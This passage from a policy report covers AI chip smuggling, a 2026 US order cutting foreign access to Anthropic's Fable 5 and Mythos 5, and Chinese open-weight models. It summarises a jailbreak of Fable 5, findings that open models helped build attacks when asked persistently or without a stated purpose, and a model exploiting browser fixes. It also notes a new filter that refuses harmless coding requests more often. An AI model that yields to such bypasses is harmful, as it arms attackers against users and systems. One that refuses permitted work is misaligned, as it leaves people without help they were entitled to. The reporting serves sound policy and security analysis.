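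A government may also see no legal duty to look for violations of US chip controls. When the first Singapore cases became public in March 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry said it honours "multilaterally-agreed" trade provisions, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*. US chip controls are unilateral, and most of their security benefits go to the United States. The host state pays for the inspectors and may lose an investor if they find a violation. American threats make enforcement more attractive, but they also give a government a reason to avoid discovering violations in its own industry.

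### Few officers abroad, and changes after delivery

The United States has its own shortage of inspectors. BIS relies on a few embassy officers, each responsible for many countries. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the agency's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though it took on far more work after 2022. American agents have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent to inspect a site and often the help of its officers.

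The Megaspeed case moved slowly, even with high-level suspicions and a cooperative host. The Entity List decision came 17 months after the on-site inspection on 24 June 2025, a delay that senators from both parties have criticised. Nvidia had decided much earlier to stop selling to the company, so the listing mainly added restrictions on other suppliers.

Criminal cases take a lot of work but can involve large sums. The two departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in South-east Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

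An inspection also shows only where chips were on the day of the visit. The operator may later move a server, or rent it to a different customer without moving it. A repeat visit would not detect the new customer. For that, an enforcer needs contracts, payment records or usage logs, which are more sensitive than a list of hardware and which host-country privacy law may protect.

### Estimates of diverted chips

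Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases or look for inconsistencies in trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most complete public estimate. The table also includes two narrower measures, from C4ADS and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Source | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chips that indictments and press investigations indicate were diverted or missing, to the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents | Some allegations may turn out to be false |
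| Epoch AI | All smuggling to China to the end of 2025, including undetected cases | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million | Nobody can observe the undetected part |
| Epoch AI | Chinese records of server imports from Malaysia ($3.8 billion) minus Malaysian records of exports to China ($0.6 billion), 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | Two countries can record the same shipment differently |
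| C4ADS | 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–25 | $13.4 million | Misses shipments whose records do not name the chip |

The upper limit of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lower limit. The lower limit roughly equals the total from documented cases, so it allows for little error in them. A single large case could therefore matter a great deal. If half of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were B200s and half were H100s, they would equal about 221,000 H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China.

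The trade gap is evidence that doesn't depend on indictments or leaked documents. Part of the gap could have innocent causes, for example if Chinese customs recorded goods as Malaysian when they had only passed through Malaysia. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. At Megaspeed's average import value of about $34,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 95,000 chips, well within the wider estimate.

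Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI figure of 20 million H100-equivalents for all the compute that leading chip designers have supplied, so the smuggled chips were 3.3% of the total. An exporter could therefore have accounted for nearly all of its chips and still have missed enough to add significantly to China's compute.

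ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Unlike Epoch AI's total, this includes compute they rent abroad. ChinaTalk attributes most of it to domestic chips and foreign rental, and less to smuggling. If that is right, the new limit on renting could reduce China's supply more than better customs checks would. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of rented compute.

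### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Fedasiuk, like many commentators, supports his case by noting that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. The figure is accurate, but it is based on where Nvidia sent its bills. Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025) reports that, when Singapore's share was about 22%, Nvidia explained that its filings list "bill to" rather than "ship to" locations, and that many customers use Singapore entities to buy products for the United States and other Western countries.

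Nvidia delivered far less to Singapore than it billed there. Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* reports a Singaporean official's statement that chips shipped to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Of every $22 billed to Singapore, at least $21 was for products that went elsewhere. Most may have gone to American data centres, as Nvidia suggests, and some went to Malaysia. The billing figure does not measure how much, if any, ended up in China.

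The 1% delivery figure has limits too. The servers in the police investigation passed through Singapore without entering its market, and the official did not make clear whether the 1% includes such goods. Nvidia and Singapore both have an interest in a low number. To settle the matter, investigators would need records from Nvidia and its server makers showing where each machine went, and published revenue tables do not include that information.

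### Proposed remedies

One way to help verify a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

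The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require such location checks on controlled chips and oblige exporters to report suspected diversion. It does not appear to have become law. Location checks could largely settle whether Megaspeed's chips are still in South-east Asia, provided the chips support the checks and respond to them. They would not resolve the dispute over renting in Thailand, because they do not identify who is using a chip.

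The check would cost a poor host state fairly little, because the chipmaker and exporter would carry out most of it. The host would have to accept that a foreign company, and through it a foreign government, could monitor machines on its territory, perhaps including those of its own ministries. It would also need reliable trusted servers nearby. Slow or indirect connections lengthen the reply time, so an honest operator in a country with poor networks could be harder to clear than one in Singapore.

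Customer checks are meant to identify who is renting. Fedasiuk thinks they should not cost much because they need only basic information that companies should already have. That is reasonable for a well-known customer, but for a company like Megaspeed, the information on the public register would not have been enough. For the checks to work, a government needs a reliable register of companies' ultimate owners, and officials to verify its entries. This is expensive for a poor state, although it would also help with tax collection and corruption cases.

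A small team could detect even a modest loss of chips by checking a random sample. Suppose Nvidia gives an inspector the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips, and the inspector picks 300 at random and asks to see them. If 1% of the chips are missing, the probability that all 300 are present is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Getting cooperation is harder, because Nvidia has to share the list, and Malaysia and Indonesia have to admit inspectors at about the same time. Megaspeed's own audit will be less convincing unless outsiders can choose the sample and see the results. C4ADS also wants checks to continue after the sale.

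Sharing customs data would probably be the most cost-effective measure for a poor host state. Malaysia and China already record their trade, and comparing their figures revealed the $3.2 billion gap. Officials who exchanged records of individual shipments could find such gaps within weeks and ask the companies to explain them. A host state would need digital records, a separate code for AI servers and rules to protect commercial secrets. It would also need data in return, which Singapore has struggled to obtain. Wong says the two governments are working on a mechanism to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement". The comparison with China also depends on Beijing continuing to publish its figures.

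The other American bill, the Remote Access Security Act, concerns renting compute. As of early November 2026, it still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. The Remote Access Rule has made the bill less urgent for its supporters, but it would give that rule a firmer legal basis. Neither bill would require Washington to answer Singapore's requests for evidence or to pay for inspectors in Indonesia.

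## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a model withdrawn from foreign users

A government can cut foreigners off from a hosted model without customs records or inspectors abroad, because the developer controls who can log in. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order lasted 18 days and ended up cutting off American customers too.

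### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

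Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

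After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to those organisations' foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

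| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners' position less clear |

In the settlement, Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious misuse, and computing power for government tests.

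### The "is informed" letter and deemed exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Such a letter binds the company as soon as it arrives, without public comment or published criteria that other companies could use to judge whether they might be next.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second is a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

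The letter also covered foreigners living in the United States, because US law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Under this "deemed exports" rule, releasing controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco counts as an export to India.

Greenberg Traurig explain that indirect use can also trigger the licence requirement. Many companies connect their own software to a model through an API, an interface that passes requests between programs automatically. If an American firm's coding tool sent requests to Fable 5, a foreign employee who used the tool could have triggered the requirement without visiting Anthropic's website. Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking internet addresses outside the United States.

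Mayer Brown doubts parts of this legal theory. Export rules cover technology needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and Lutnick's letter named no such item. The letter also contradicted BIS's earlier guidance on remote access. It required a licence for every foreigner, whereas the military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its fear.

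BIS's later argument for the Remote Access Rule would not justify Lutnick's letter, because that argument depends on shipments of chips, and Anthropic's foreign customers received only model outputs. BIS has since deleted its control on model weights, but the letter did not rely on that control, so Commerce could presumably send another letter.

No court seems to have ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the judge little to decide. Four members of Congress from both parties also wrote to Lutnick. They asked whether Commerce had skipped the public notice that the statute requires for new controls on emerging technologies, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent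 Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. He did not set out the evidence. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Semafor reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. They reportedly had a South Korean telecoms provider in mind.

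The argument for acting fast was reasonable. Fable 5 was in effect Mythos 5 behind filters. If users could get past the filters, the public would have a hacking tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Officials could not be sure within a few days how much the bypass let users do. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so a Chinese agency would probably have to use an account registered elsewhere. This may be why Lutnick did not limit the order to a few hostile countries.

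Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. On this view, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

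The company also objected to the standard of recalling a model over a narrow bypass, or "jailbreak". Testers can find these in every model on the market, so applying that standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

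Anthropic wanted its product back, and its tests covered only the bypass Amazon had reported, so they could not rule out a worse one. The company expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But the government published no evidence of such a jailbreak, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

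Anthropic responded by training a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The filter works the same way whether the user is American or Kenyan. The licence requirement was therefore poorly suited to the flaw, though it gave officials the leverage to demand a repair.

### What developing countries lost

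Unlike American chip rules, the order did not sort countries into groups. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* notes that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin.

Few users in poorer countries can have depended on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for three days. It was also expensive. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that a million output tokens (short pieces of text) cost $50, compared with $3.48 for a leading Chinese model. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed online throughout.

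Mythos was a more serious loss, at least in India. Selected Indian companies and government agencies had received early access that month and were testing it on software security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. India had joined Project Glasswing only weeks earlier. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, Das and Aryan (2026) report that a senior official said the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. He expected the effect on Indian users to be temporary and the lasting damage to be to Anthropic's revenue. The government nevertheless began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

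Indian executives reacted more strongly. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the AI investment platform Activate, said he used to defend domestic AI by asking what would happen if the United States one day cut off access, and had not expected it to happen so soon. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity firm Sequretek, thought the loss of Fable 5 hardly mattered but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. He worried more that foreign suppliers could withdraw access at any time.

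*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a national AI fund of $5 billion a year. But Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, opposed spending tens of billions of dollars of public money on frontier models. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he recommends smaller Indian and Chinese open models and points out that the chips for training large ones are also restricted. A country that replaces a hosted American model with its own may therefore still need American permission to buy the chips.

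Some of the people who called for Indian AI also sell it, including Vembu and Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of the model developer Sarvam. They may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what buyers did than to what founders posted that weekend.

Governments in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia do not appear to have made comparable statements, and Mint's example of a hospital in Nairobi is hypothetical. These governments may have had less to lose, since few of their institutions seem to have had Mythos. The outage may also have ended before most ministries had taken a position. India's response is therefore weak evidence of how developing countries in general saw the affair.

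### Whether users moved to other models

Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models as alternatives to Mythos and Fable, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026), which draws partly on TechCrunch's reporting. Hong Kong shares of the Chinese developer Z.ai rose over 30% in one day after it released a new open model and advertised it as one that no government could withdraw. Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena, which ranks AI models, told Fortune (2026) that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor.

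Launches and share prices show what companies and investors expected, but they are weak evidence of what customers did. Gordon reports that the four most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But his figures cover the week that ended just after the shutdown, so most of that use came before anyone had lost access. The most convenient replacement was Anthropic's own older model, and customers who switched to it would have stayed with the company.

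The claim that the order drove developing countries to Chinese models is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require comparing usage by country in May and August, and separating the effect of the shutdown from the ongoing effect of lower Chinese prices.

### Access limited by the developer itself

Anthropic had restricted its strongest model before any government told it to. It judged an earlier version of Mythos too powerful for general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to institutions that would look for flaws in important software. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, including Japan and South Korea. Even if all the other countries were developing economies, more than 100 countries in the World Bank's low- and middle-income groups had no participant. India is the clearest example of a developing country that took part, though press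 reports describe its participants only as selected companies and agencies.

OpenAI also limited access to a new model on 26 June. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of "trusted partners" and gave officials their names. Neither Semafor nor Mayer Brown names a developing-country body in that group. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards broader release.

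A developer's partner list and a government order harm those they exclude in different ways. Most of the world never had Mythos, so its companies could not build products around it and then lose them, as Indian firms had begun to do. A developer also has more reason to add users, because it earns money from each customer, while an official who approves another foreign partner gains little and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

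During June the two kinds of restriction began to merge. Lutnick's second letter replaced Anthropic's own choice of partners with a government-approved list, and Washington put American organisations first. On 30 June, although the licence requirement was gone, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. In its 1 July update, Anthropic wrote that access was "now restored" but did not specify for whom.

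How much exclusion harms defenders depends on what software they run. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a widely used operating system or browser, the maker can issue a fix to everyone, and a bank in Lagos benefits without having used Mythos. The bank gets no help with payment software its own staff wrote, or with old systems that nobody updates. Published fixes may also put it at new risk, since attackers can study them to find the flaw and then target organisations that have not installed them.

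Neehar Pathare, the head of the Indian cybersecurity firm 63SATS, said that without Mythos, Indian companies would go back to taking weeks instead of hours to repair a flaw. He sells security services, and the Indian institutions he had in mind were still designing their systems around the model, so his estimate is based more on a hoped-for improvement than on a measured loss. It is still reasonable to expect slower repairs without Mythos if the model is as good as Anthropic says.

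If ordinary models can find the same flaws as Mythos, the restriction does little harm to excluded countries but also gives little protection. The stronger Mythos is than other models, the better the case for keeping it from attackers, and the more a hospital or bank loses by going without it.

### Easy to switch off, hard to rely on

Of the four points at which a state can intervene, a hosted model is the easiest to control. Officials do not have to trace resellers or check a data centre's customers, and no published copies are in circulation. Commerce needed to send only one letter to Anthropic, an American company that faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic shut the models down the same evening, whereas 17 months passed between the American inspection of Megaspeed and the Entity List decision on that company.

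The control took effect quickly, but Anthropic could not turn the models off only for foreigners. American customers lost access too and added to the pressure to end the control. If developers start to verify every user's nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and the US government would then have less reason to lift it quickly.

The same features make a hosted model risky for a bank or a ministry abroad to rely on. A chip that a Kenyan university already owns keeps working after a new export rule, at least until it needs repair, whereas a hosted model stops at once. Its foreign users get no notice, no statement of reasons and no easy way to appeal. Cloud contracts commonly promise 99.9% uptime, which allows just under nine hours of interruption a year, compared with the 432 hours in an eighteen-day interruption.

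A second supplier protects against only some risks. Japan suggested after the shutdown that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. That would protect it from an order against Anthropic, but not from one that covered all American developers. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects companies and governments to consider models from outside the United States until Washington explains how it will judge new models. Switching also costs money, because a bank, for example, has to test the replacement and check that it meets the bank's rules on customer data.

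The damage to trust could hurt the United States too. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers worldwide adopting their best models. European officials complained about their new dependence on decisions in Washington, but a large European economy can credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere or finance its own developers. Kenya has much less bargaining power, and its banks would have to plan for an interruption they could not predict or shorten.

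## Chinese open-weight models: releases no other state can withdraw

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and the GLM series from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can take these models away from anyone who has already downloaded them, so a bank in Nairobi that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a letter like Lutnick's.

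### What a developer gives up by publishing

When a developer sells access to a hosted model, every request passes through computers it controls. It can look for misuse, ban a customer, improve a weak filter or shut the model down, as Anthropic did in June. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

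Safeguards inside the model are also weak protection. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training only changes the weights, and whoever holds the weights can change them again. Users often don't even need to change the weights. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that an unmodified copy of the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI repeated the request until it complied.

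Honest users benefit from the loss of control. A health ministry, for example, can run the model without sending patient records abroad and adapt it to local needs. It can also keep using the same version for years, because the developer can't change or withdraw the ministry's copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the first closed model that scored about as well as the open one and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. By this measure, the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

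On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

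The table adds CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It also adds a newer cyber estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Open model | What the test covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
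| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The differences come partly from which models and tests are chosen. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a benchmark that asks models to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. Averaging over many easy tests will make the gap look small.

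Public benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has prepared for them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

A gap in months also doesn't show how much weaker the open models are. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If closed models suddenly improve, the same four months will represent a larger difference in ability. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

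### Who uses Chinese models

Some developers in poorer countries build directly on Chinese weights. The Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI based its Sunflower models for Ugandan languages on Qwen 3. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme in a high-income country, has also used Qwen for a model aimed at South-east Asian languages. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models and now face uncertainty over future versions.

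Criminals also use Chinese open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Download figures show fast growth but give little information about where it happened. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek became widely known only that month, so the increase starts from a low base. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, CAISI reported. It had less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

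These download counts cannot establish how many people use the models, because one download may serve a whole university, while an automated system may download the same files every night. When a health ministry chooses an open-weight model for its privacy, its use never appears in public data. Gordon's figures from the OpenRouter marketplace measure use, but only by customers who pay through that service. Use of Chinese models has probably grown quickly worldwide, but the available data do not show what share of AI use in developing economies these models account for.

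### What it costs to run free weights

Suppose the government of a low-income country wants to run an open model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Several Chinese developers have published models of about this size. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The chips must hold the weights, plus some working data for each conversation, in their own fast memory.

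| Server with eight chips | Memory per chip | Total memory | Servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1 |

One server with eight H200 chips can hold the model with 128 gigabytes of memory to spare. The chips would cost about $270,000 at $34,000 each, the average value of Megaspeed's imports. The server would use about 98,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which would cost nearly $15,000 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government would also need a second server for repairs and breakdowns, and at least a few engineers.

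Malawi's national budget for 2025/26 was about 8 trillion kwacha, roughly $4.6 billion at the official exchange rate. Two servers would cost around 0.01% of that, so the state could afford them for a research institute or a ministry. A public service would need many more. If one server can answer 100 people at once, and one million Malawians use the service with 1% of them online at any moment, the government would need 100 servers. Their chips would cost $27 million, about 0.6% of the budget, and the hardware will be outdated in a few years.

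Renting is often cheaper. AISI estimated that one of its long hacking tests, which used 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The price of one server's chips would cover about 5,900 such tests with GLM-5.2, or nearly 230,000 with DeepSeek. If a host cuts off service, the government can move the same model to another host, which is much easier than replacing a closed model. However, renting a server still exposes the government's data to a foreign company.

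A ministry in Jakarta can download Qwen without anyone's permission, but under the Remote Access Rule its supplier needs an American licence to ship even one H200 server to Indonesia.

Many uses don't need a model of this size. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards match frontier performance within a year. This supports Gill's argument that developing economies can gain a lot from small, cheap tools.

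### The dispute over the strongest models

Advocates of open release emphasise independence and cost. A country that holds the weights can adapt a model to languages that no American company finds profitable, and it cannot lose the model in an 18-day shutdown. Open weights also help safety researchers, and AISI relies on them for some of its work.

Critics mostly accept these benefits but object to publishing models that are good at causing harm. Hospitals don't need a model that can break into networks, but criminals could use one. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The poorest organisations are often the slowest to install updates, so publishing such a model could hurt them most.

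AISI values the gap between open and closed models because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. But only defenders with access to the best closed models can make full use of this time. A bank in Lagos outside Project Glasswing spends that time waiting for others to find the flaws in its systems, and when an open model catches up, the bank and its attackers get that model on the same day. Supporters of open release can therefore argue that withholding weights protects rich countries more than poor ones.

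Anthropic found that weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, but CAISI's results show that the strongest closed models are still far better at building attacks. Withholding the weights of such a model would keep a valuable tool from criminals.

The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the few models that score very well on tests of attack skills, and weak for all others. Even for those few, delaying release might achieve most of the benefit, provided defenders everywhere received help in the meantime. Neither side can be sure which models to restrict, because one that looks dangerous this year may look ordinary next year.

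Some Chinese developers now try to remove the most dangerous abilities from their models before publishing them. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August. Someone with enough data and compute might train the missing skills back in. AISI says no current method guarantees safety, but thinks a combination of methods could reduce the risk.

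Chinese models have other drawbacks for foreign users. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones, so a company takes a greater risk if it lets a DeepSeek model read its email. CAISI also found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### China's draft controls on its own models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for some tools that help find software flaws.

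The ministries also want to require licences for the weights and private know-how of leading large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

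The first test uses the same figure as the BIS control on closed weights, and no Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2×10^25 operations. Four models met the second test, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers could avoid it by building slightly smaller models, but the top-ten test might still cover those, since the draft does not say whose rankings count. The scope is still unclear, because the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower control, limited to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

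The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open source. The table follows its answers to journalists, published in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

| How a foreign user gets a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | No control |
| Downloads newly published weights | The developer needs a licence, which should be nearly automatic |
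| Uses a copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | The developer needs a licence, which may be automatic |
| Runs a copy the developer supplies for the user's own servers | The developer needs a licence |
| Uses the model through an app, website or API | No control |

In June the US government cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model but did not restrict published weights. China proposes to let foreigners use its hosted models freely but require developers to get permission before sending weights abroad. Its plan therefore favours the form of access that a supplier can later withdraw.

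China also promises easier terms for technology exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it initiated. A developing country that joined might therefore get Chinese models on better terms than one that did not.

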